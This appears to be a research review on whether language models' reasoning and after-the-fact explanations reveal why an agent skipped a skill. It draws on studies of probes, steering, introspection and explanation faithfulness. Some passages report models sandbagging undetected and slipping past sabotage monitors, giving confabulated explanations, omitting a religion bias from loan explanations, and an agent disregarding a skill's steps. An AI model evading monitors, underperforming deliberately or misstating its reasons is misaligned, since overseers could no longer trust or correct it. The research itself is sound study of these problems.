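On anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect and the models rarely needed their reasoning, yet false reasoning changed more than half of their answers. The early signal was evidently a strong leaning that later text could still override.

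Prediction was weakest on logic puzzles, where reasoning tended to help most. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on these puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%. Deciding whether a tool plainly fits a request may be more like spotting the iPhone than solving a puzzle, which would help explain the high scores in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Choosing to open a skill for the Zurich claim may take more reasoning, because the request and the description share few words.

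### Steering changes the reasoning too

The steering experiments can't isolate what happens before the reasoning. The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it to the prompt and to every token that followed, including the reasoning and the call itself. A better test would steer the model only once, just before the first reasoning token.

One result suggests that the reasoning contributes to the choice. At the strongest setting, steering added calls on 62% of When2Call requests when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but on only 29% when it answered without reasoning. If the reasoning had no effect on the choice, the two rates should be similar. Longer reasoning gives steering more tokens to act on, and each sentence written under its influence then affects the next.

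The model also tended to have originally reasoned for longer about the choices that steering changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens where steering added a call and 158 where it failed to. The original reasoning was longer for changed choices in all eight combinations of model, test and direction, though in one the difference was negligible. Long reasoning may mean that the model had no firm leaning at the start, in which case steering mostly changed choices that the model had not yet settled.

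Strong steering can also damage the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also steered their models throughout the reasoning, which changed more answers than steering with random directions of the same size. Sometimes the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Sometimes it reasoned correctly but ignored the result, as when it stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the claim that they were.

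The second pattern is good evidence that an answer can change without support from the written argument. But Cox and colleagues also had a judge model reclassify a random 200 of these cases to check its consistency, and it had originally labeled 108 of them as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Those cases look more like damaged reasoning than reasoning written to justify an early decision.

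Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained to reason, GPT-OSS 20B. Steering changed its answers only slightly more often than steering in a random direction did, even on anachronisms, where a probe could predict the answer well. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models determine more of the answer while they reason. But steering clearly affected Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models, so the difference may come from the model, the task or the steering method.

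### Choices that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice that resembles leaving a tool unused. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to say something useful or stay silent. As with tools, doing nothing was often correct, since only about 13% of the moments called for the assistant to speak. These are the AUROC scores for predicting the choice when the model reasoned first:

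| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier that saw only the text | 0.631 |
| Probe before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Probe 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Here the probe added almost nothing to what the text alone revealed until more than three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The method can detect an early decision, because a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997 when the researchers trained the same model to answer directly.

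Mendi and Bent also found that mixing examples from different sources can make a choice look settled earlier than it was. Most of the moments for speaking came from one kind of text and many of the silent moments from another, so a probe could score well just by telling the texts apart. They avoided this by comparing only similar examples. The Berkeley test in *Therefore I am. I Think* combined two collections, one for each correct choice, so its early scores may be too high for the same reason.

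The evidence for a late decision is also limited, because it comes from 196 short extracts and four points in the reasoning. On full conversations, a probe applied before the reasoning did somewhat better than the text alone, though much worse than one applied at the end.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026; not the group that wrote *SKILL-USE*) found no early signal of the final answer on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles after writing out its reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt picked its final answer only 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. A different kind of probe might have found a signal, but the result fits a task in which the model has to work through several steps.

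### When a probe reads the next words

A probe that does find an answer may only be detecting what the model is about to write. In the same puzzles, Han and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy at several points before the model first mentioned the answer in its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

The researchers then looked at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was only 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

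This makes it less clear what the near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning mean. At that point the model is about to write the call or the reply, so a probe may just be detecting the coming output. The same objection applies to the 0.976 in *Why2Speak*. Detecting the coming output doesn't easily explain high scores before the reasoning, because the model usually restates the request next.

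Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the option the model would mention next. This was true even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, when the probe's accuracy on the final answer was 40 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common letter. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result.

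### Replacing the reasoning

A more direct test of whether the reasoning matters is to change it and check whether the choice changes. When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its choices changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed, so the first result may not mean that the missing half mattered.

Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Without reasoning, this model almost always speaks, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, and any disruption makes it more likely to speak. The fair comparison is between half the real reasoning and the filler. The real reasoning preserved the original choice 12.6 percentage points more often, so its content had a real but modest influence.

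The same figures show that turning on reasoning can change the behaviour a developer wants to explain. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B spoke at only 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when speaking would have been useful, up from 2.6%. If a developer turns on reasoning to find out why an agent skips a tool, the agent may start skipping it more or less often, and the reasoning would then describe the new behaviour.

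### Comparing the stated reason with the activations

Mendi and Bent also tried to check the reasons themselves. Each conversation gave the assistant one of five kinds of reason to speak, such as a factual error or an undefined term. Before the model began reasoning, a probe identified the kind about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. So the activations contained information about the problem in the conversation well before they clearly indicated whether the model would speak.

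The informative cases are the 89 in which the reason the model wrote down differed from the one in the dataset. Before the reasoning, the probe matched the dataset's reason in 35% of them and the stated reason in 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the end of the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 40% and the dataset's in 20%.

One interpretation is that the model formed its reason while writing instead of reporting one it already had. But by the end of the reasoning, the activations also contain information about the text just written, so the probe may only be detecting the stated explanation. The labels are also weak, because GPT-5 assigned the stated reasons to categories, and two people who labelled 120 of the same texts agreed with each other on only 38%. The comparison therefore can't settle whether the stated reasons were faithful.

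### Models that can control what they write

Developers also monitor written reasoning for bad behaviour, and how well this works depends on the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means it is harder to tell from Astra's reasoning what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the decrease "substantial".

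OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning.

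These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and an agent preparing an expense claim normally has no such instruction. They don't suggest that Astra conceals why it skips a skill. But they do weaken the common inference that a model didn't register the expenses skill if its reasoning never mentions it. That inference depends on the model writing down whatever affects its choice, which is less safe to assume the better the model can control its reasoning.

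## Is a model's explanation after the fact accurate?

A model's later explanation of a choice is often partly accurate, but readers can't tell from the wording which part to trust. In tests on 18 models, a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. Some models can also detect certain changes in their own activations, though not reliably. A decision to skip a skill is harder to explain than a decision to call one, because the transcript may contain nothing about the skipped skill.

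### What the model can draw on

Suppose the expenses agent finished the claim without opening the expenses skill, and the employee asks why. The model can draw on the transcript of the run, including any reasoning the harness kept, and on general knowledge from its training about how people and agents explain such choices, for example by saying the task looked simple. It may also have some access to its own earlier activations.

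Such access is possible because a language model computes the activations for each new token partly from those at earlier tokens. While writing its answer, the model can therefore use information from the point where it first processed the employee's request. If that information includes a trace of the cause, the trace could affect the answer. The model loses this access if the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, because it then computes its activations from the summary. The access is also lost if the employee switches to another model, which has different activations for the same text.

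An answer based only on the transcript can still be correct, for example if it repeats a reason the agent wrote before starting. But the employee could have read that reason herself, and it may not have been the cause.

### People also guess at their reasons

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. When people explain a response, they seem to rely on their beliefs about what would plausibly cause it. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave the pair's position as a reason.

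Guesses of this kind are often right, because many choices have the causes people would expect. They are most likely to be wrong when people wouldn't think of the real cause, such as an item's position on a table. Some influences on models are also unexpected, such as the order in which tools are listed. A model that picks the first of two nearly identical tools because of its position, and then explains the choice by the tool's features, is making the same mistake as the shoppers.

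Later critics argued that people do have access to some of these processes, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They proposed studying when people have this access. For language models, too, this is a more useful question than whether they have any access.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match its computation. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Psychologists call an account like this a confabulation, meaning that the speaker made it up without intending to deceive. The sum was correct, so checking it would not have exposed the false explanation.

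### Evidence of limited introspection

To test whether a model can report on its own activations, a researcher needs to know what they contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore used activation steering to add a known concept to them. In one conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" this way, then added the concept of text in capital letters and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

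Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

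Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The connection is internal, and doesn't run through text the model has already written.
- The model has registered the state in some way, and isn't just being pushed to produce a word.

He accepts that his experiments don't directly establish the last condition. Many ordinary explanations fail the third condition. If the expenses agent's transcript contains "this is a simple claim", a later answer that repeats this may be accurate, but the model could have got it by reading the transcript.

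Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for an explanation after the fact. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its earlier output therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the transcript. Its claim that the word was intentional was also false, since Lindsey had written the word himself.

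He concludes that this ability is highly unreliable and depends on the context. Even in a successful trial, most of the answer may be confabulated. For instance, Claude described the injected thought as "overly intense", a detail that nothing in the experiment supports.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models with public weights also detect injected concepts at modest rates, without false alarms. Base models lacked this ability, which emerged during the later training that turns them into assistants.

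### Noticing that something happened without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. The first two rows of the table give shares of the usable replies, each at the layer with the highest rate.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
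| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If they could partly read the concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people invent an explanation to go with a real signal.

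A second experiment supports the distinction between detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the injected word, so that the word appeared in the transcript. At every layer tested, this helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The models evidently used the visible text to fill in what they couldn't read internally.

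The detection rates probably overestimate introspection, because injection also made the models more likely to answer yes to other questions. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection.

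Claude may be better at identifying the content, since Lindsey counted only trials where the model also named the concept. But injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway, so some of those correct answers may not come from introspection either.

The model's answer might combine the two, which would be worrying for the employee. The model might detect that something about the run was unusual and then give the most familiar reason for skipping a skill.

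### What a model can put into words

A model can also use information that it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of Claude's activations that it is in a position to talk about. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much a small change in the activations there affects the last layer, at the same token or a later one:

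J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer. The average covers a thousand prompts, so it captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general. The researchers used J_ℓ to get a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Adding a word's direction makes the model more likely to say that word at some point.

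They then split Claude's representations of various concepts into a reportable part, made up of a few of these directions, and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. To test what each part does, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and while the model was running, they swapped one part of the chosen item's representation for the same part of another item's. The new item was among Claude's five most probable answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the reportable parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size.

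What Claude can report also depends on the question it is asked. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and it used that grammatical information to answer two different questions. When the researchers asked it to predict the word, it correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among its reportable concepts. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear among them as Claude read the passage.

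In that experiment, the question came before the passage, but the employee asks hers after the agent has finished, and later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens. If the cause of the omission was never in a form the model could report, the model might still extract something from those activations while it answers. Or it might reread the request and the list of skills and form a new opinion about whether the skill was needed. That opinion could be sensible, but it wouldn't be a report of what happened.

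The method captures the reportable part only approximately, and it works best for concepts that correspond to a single token. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude doesn't need the reportable part for most of what it does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. The tests of verbal report used simple items such as sports and languages. It isn't clear whether starting work without opening a skill involves reportable concepts.

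### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with the true cause, because they don't know the true cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model explains that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should be able to predict its answer for a younger patient. The test has four steps:

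1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and predicts the answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

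The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the plain gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative score means it lowers accuracy.

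Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The 18 models had normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5% and plain gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. So the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes.

Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the remaining mistakes, but not most. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer to each case would have scored only 77.8%, but the model's explanations scored 35.6%.

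### How much of this is self-knowledge?

A sensible explanation could help a predictor even if its author knew nothing about the model's internal workings. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
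|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests the explanations contain some self-knowledge. Part of the advantage may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, also had a small advantage.

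The other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. An explanation's usefulness therefore seems to come mostly from a good general understanding of the case, which any capable model could supply. If the employee gave the agent's transcript to a different model and asked why the agent didn't open the skill, she might get an answer nearly as good as the agent's own.

### Explanations that mislead

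After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. For most frontier models, the rate was between 6% and 9%.

In one dilemma, a car could either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, and the first answer alone would not have shown that the model applied it inconsistently.

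The average normalised gain from explanations ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes, so the overall average is a poor guide to how far to trust an explanation in a new setting. Each case was a short list of features with a yes-or-no answer, which is much simpler than an agent's run. In some trials, the model also gave its explanation before its answer.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical of tests that alter a model's input. They point out that a model's answers can vary between identical runs, that removing a comma can change an answer, and that artificial inputs may contain patterns the model can exploit. These objections apply less to the study by Mayne and colleagues, who used real cases and estimated the effect of randomness for two of the models.

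Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that models have no access to the process that produced their answers. The injection experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for some models and some internal states. But Herrewijnen and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on the claim. They argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that people should treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than a record of how the model decided.

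### Influences that models don't mention

An explanation can also contain only true statements but leave out the factor that changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions when models decided on job applicants, loans and university admissions. They used a language model to propose features that might affect the decisions, then created two versions of each application that differed in one feature and compared the decisions.

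In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the approval held that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

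Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing an applicant's religion changed the decision, Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. Arcuschin and colleagues count an influence as unmentioned if it has a statistically significant effect and the model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where changing it alters the decision. They found at least one unmentioned influence in each of the seven models they tested, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

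Because the effects are small, most individual explanations that leave out religion may well be accurate. Religion's influence is visible only across many pairs of applications, so a user who reads one explanation at a time is unlikely to notice it.

The method may also miss some cases because it counts a feature as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as irrelevant. A model that was influenced by an applicant's background while denying it would pass. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it noted them as irrelevant. Frequent mentions don't establish that a model has identified its reasons correctly, although they make its reasoning look more open.

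The model gave these explanations in its reasoning for each decision, not in response to a later question. A later explanation would probably have the same gaps, since the model would have that reasoning in its context. The loan decisions also suggest how an explanation for skipping a skill could mislead even if it is true. The Zurich claim may be simple, but the agent may have skipped the skill for another reason.

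### When a description changes the report

Agents can also report on themselves while they work. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports depend on the state of the task or on the wording of a tool's description. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each tool call, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its distress from 1 to 7. Szeider treats these ratings as outputs and makes no assumption about whether the models feel anything.

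In some runs, the model also had a tool named reset_state, described as recommended for moments of "processing strain" and able to return the system to a neutral state. In other runs, the extra tool was check_status, which had a plain technical description. Neither tool affected the task, which remained impossible.

After the models called reset_state, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one example, Claude went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. After check_status, Claude's ratings didn't change on average, and GPT-5.1's fell by only 0.08 points.

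Szeider then kept the soothing description of reset_state but made the tool return a neutral reply. The ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when Szeider warned in the prompt that such language was cosmetic and told the model to rate only its progress.

Some of the drop may have happened without the tool, because the models were told in its description to use it when strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones. But that tendency can't easily explain why the models with reset_state also gave lower ratings over the session as a whole.

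The ratings describe a state, not a reason for choosing a tool, but they are still grounds for caution about what agents report after using one. If a skill's description promises "fully compliant claims", an agent may report that a claim is compliant even if the skill's instructions include no check.

### Training models to name their influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to explain their answers more accurately. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because he wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that he wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

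For each question, the researchers recorded whether the insertion changed the answer (influence, I) and whether the explanation mentioned it (mention, M). During training, the model received a reward of 1 if I and M matched and 0 if they didn't, so it got no reward for hiding an influence or for mentioning a word that hadn't changed the answer. The final score is the correlation between I and M over the whole dataset, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0.

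Before training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored close to 0, meaning their explanations were hardly more likely to mention an insertion that had changed the answer than one that had not. Training raised the score to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question the models had not trained on.

The researchers also trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this well, with a correlation above 0.66. But their explanations still often left out influences that they could now identify when asked directly.

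The models may have improved without gaining general self-knowledge. They might have learned which kinds of words tend to change answers, which doesn't require examining their own activations. Training on random words gave Llama some ability to report the influence of a user's stated opinion, but it did not do this for Qwen, and training on stated opinions did not help either model report the influence of random words. There is therefore little reason to expect this training to help an agent explain why it skipped a skill.

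### Why a skipped skill is harder to explain

None of these studies asked a model to explain why it had left a tool or skill unused. The closest cases are the rejected loans and the negative diagnoses, where the model had to answer yes or no, so the transcript records its decision. An agent, however, can leave a skill unopened without recording a decision.

A call also contains details that help to check an explanation. If the expenses agent converts an amount from Swiss francs, the currency code in the call fits an explanation that mentions the Swiss receipt. A skill that the agent didn't open leaves no such details. What the model can later report depends on how the omission came about:

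| Why the skill stayed closed | Evidence in the transcript | What the model can report from it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote that it could do without the skill | The sentence | The stated reason, which may not be the cause |
| The agent planned to open it but made no call | The plan and the calls that followed | That it didn't carry out the plan, but not why |
| The model never registered the skill as relevant | The skill's entry and the agent's other actions | No specific cause |
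| The model was likely to open it, but the software happened to pick another token | The skill's entry and the agent's other actions | No specific cause |

When the transcript contains no specific cause, only information from the model's earlier activations could help it give the right one. But the injection experiments tested whether models detect something researchers have added. If the model never identified the expenses skill as relevant, its activations may contain no rejected option to detect.

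The employee's question, "Why didn't you open the skill?", also makes an inaccurate explanation more likely, because it presupposes that the agent had a reason. Suppose the agent had a 60% chance of opening the skill and by chance didn't. An accurate answer would be that it usually opens the skill for such requests and that nothing specific prevented it this time. The model is more likely to offer a reason, because that is how people normally answer such a question. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models also tend to agree with their users, so if she suggests that the claim looked too simple, the model may well agree that this was the reason.

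An agent's failure to use a skill may not be a single event. In a run of 40 turns, the agent could have opened the skill on any turn. It might have missed that the skill was relevant at first, recognised this when it reached the Swiss receipt, and by then have been committed to another approach. A one-sentence explanation would have to leave most of this out.

Researchers could adapt the prediction test to skipped skills. They would ask the agent why it skipped a skill, change the request or the skill's description, and check whether the explanation helps another model predict whether the agent now opens the skill. If the agent skips the skill in 95 of 100 altered cases, a predictor that always answers "skipped" is right 95% of the time. Each additional correct prediction would then raise the normalised gain by 20 percentage points, so a few lucky guesses could make a useless explanation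 look informative. The test would work better with cases in which the agent opens the skill about half the time, and with several runs of each case to separate the effect of the change from chance.

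## Can a model diagnose why it skipped a skill?

A model can't reliably tell why it didn't open a skill, but it can often suggest how to make itself open the skill next time. Developers ask their agents for both a diagnosis and a fix, and they can easily mistake a useful suggestion for a correct diagnosis. The suggestions are most valuable when someone measures whether they work.

### What developers ask

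For a skill that never loads on its own, Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* recommends asking Claude, "When would you use the [skill name] skill?" Claude will quote the description back, and the author can add whatever is missing. Like asking Claude to list its skills, this is a quick way to check what information reached the model. But the guide gives no evidence that it makes skills load more often, and an agent that can recite a description may still not act on it.

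Anthropic's skill-creator shows Claude the requests for which an agent wrongly opened a skill or failed to open it, and asks Claude to propose a better description. This method doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. The only published evidence of its effect is a reported improvement on five of Anthropic's six public skills, with no rates given.

### Excuses and rebuttals in Superpowers

Jesse Vincent, a software developer, has made much more use of the reasons agents give. He and his colleagues at Prime Radiant develop *Superpowers*, a collection of skills for coding agents, with starting instructions that tell the agent to use them.

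The starting instructions include a table called Red Flags, which pairs thoughts that might lead an agent to skip a skill with replies. In the copy in Tessl's *using superpowers*, the reply to "This is just a simple question" is "Questions are tasks. Check for skills." If the agent wants more context first, the reply is that the skill check comes before any clarifying questions. The instructions also require the agent to open a skill if there is even a 1% chance that the skill applies.

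The project adds rebuttals as agents give new excuses. In *testing skills with subagents*, a copy of its testing guide, a skill's author gives an agent a scenario with one correct option and revises the skill if the agent chooses another. If the agent has read the skill and still chooses wrongly, the author asks it how different wording could have made the correct option clear. Addy Osmani uses similar tables in his collection of skills, which include the excuse that a task is too simple to need a specification. Agents may repeat that excuse because it is often the real cause, or because it is the most natural answer when someone asks why a step is missing.

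There is little evidence that the rebuttals work. Vincent's team kept the Red Flags table unchanged when it shortened the starting instructions in June 2026, but the release notes in NewReleases' *github obra/superpowers v6.1.0* include no figures for the table's effect. The same release stopped inserting the starting instructions in Codex because agents there reliably opened skills without them.

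The team did test similar arguments in a different skill, which tells agents to write tests before code. According to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), deleting a section of rebuttals cut test-first behaviour from 8 out of 10 to 5 out of 10 when the prompt pressed the agent to write the tests afterwards. The team then moved the rebuttals into that skill's table of excuses.

Even if the deletion made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, although according to the notes, the results on Claude and Codex agreed. The test also measures whether an agent follows a skill, not whether it opens one. It doesn't show that the excuses caused the earlier failures either, because extra arguments for writing tests first might help whatever the cause was.

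### The excuse and the broken hook

In one case, the developers found a hidden fault after the model had explained its behaviour. The account comes from *Superpowers v4.3.0* (Claude, 2026), a blog post that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at Vincent's request after making the changes it describes.

Vincent wanted Claude Code to discuss a design with the user before building anything, and the Superpowers plugin had a brainstorming skill for this. He and Claude prepared three versions of the plugin with different skill wording, ran the same prompt with each and recorded every tool call. With the original wording, the agent opened the brainstorming skill, ignored its steps, opened another skill for interface design and tried to start building the project.

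When Vincent asked why, Claude replied that the skill required a design in sections of 200 to 300 words, which seemed absurd for a to-do list, so it had treated the whole process as excessive. Vincent also asked what would have stopped it, which led to a passage in the skill against thinking "this is too simple to need a design". The revision also banned writing code before the user approved a design, and added a checklist and a diagram of the process.

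They also found a fault in a hook, a program that the harness runs at a set moment. The hook was supposed to insert the starting instructions at the beginning of each session, but it ran in the background, so the harness didn't wait for it and the instructions never reached the model. The logs showed no error. After the team fixed both the hook and the wording, the agent followed the process and stopped to ask for approval.

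The missing instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had opened the brainstorming skill and had its steps in context. The complaint about section length also matches something in the skill. But the missing text included an instruction to turn a skill's checklist into tasks and complete them, which could easily have changed what the agent did. The post doesn't report the number of runs or a test of either fix alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It still concludes that the agent had "rationalized" its way past advisory wording, which is another self-explanation.

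Similar faults have occurred since. Releasebot's copy of the notes describes a quoting error that stopped the starting instructions from loading on Windows, and a fault in Hermes, another harness, that listed every Superpowers skill with a blank description.

Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* (2026) reports a related problem with agents that review code. Five reviewers received a code change without the task description, and none of them pointed out that it was missing. They judged the change against the project's general rules instead, and still gave confident verdicts on whether it met the specification.

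### Three questions that sound alike

While planning the brainstorming tests, Claude had suggested asking the model what it would do first. Vincent objected that this was different from seeing what it did. The model gave the right answer every time it was asked, then skipped the process when told to do the work. Questions about skills fall into three kinds, each with its own test:

| Question | What it tests | How to check the answer |
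|---|---|---|
| Which skill fits this task? | Whether the model can match a request to a description | Compare it with a list of relevant skills prepared beforehand |
| Would you open it? | Whether the model can predict its own behaviour | Run the task many times and measure the trigger rate |
| Why didn't you open it? | Whether the model can identify the cause of an omission | Change the suspected cause and run the task again |

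The first question has a correct answer even if the agent never acts on it. GLM-5, for example, named 82.5% of the relevant skills from a long list but opened only 20.9% of them while working.

Answering the second question requires a forecast. If the expenses agent opens the skill in 30% of runs, the accurate answer is "probably not". A model is likely to answer "yes" because a good agent should open the skill, but that answers the first question instead. Asking in advance can also change the behaviour. In the Svelte test, an instruction to judge each skill before starting raised activation from about half of the matching prompts to all of them. A "yes" followed by a correct call therefore doesn't show what the agent would have done if it hadn't been asked.

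The third question is about one past run. Even a model that knew its trigger rate was 30% might not know why the rate was so low, or whether anything in particular had gone wrong in that run.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Models can learn to predict some simple things about their own output. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to an input, such as what the second character of the reply would be. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was trained on Llama's behaviour and given the same questions about Llama, but answered only 31.8% correctly. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour.

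This suggests that the models had some information about themselves that an observer couldn't learn from examples. But the ability didn't extend to more complex tasks, including ones with longer outputs. Predicting whether an agent will open a skill at some point in a 40-turn run is much harder than predicting a single character.

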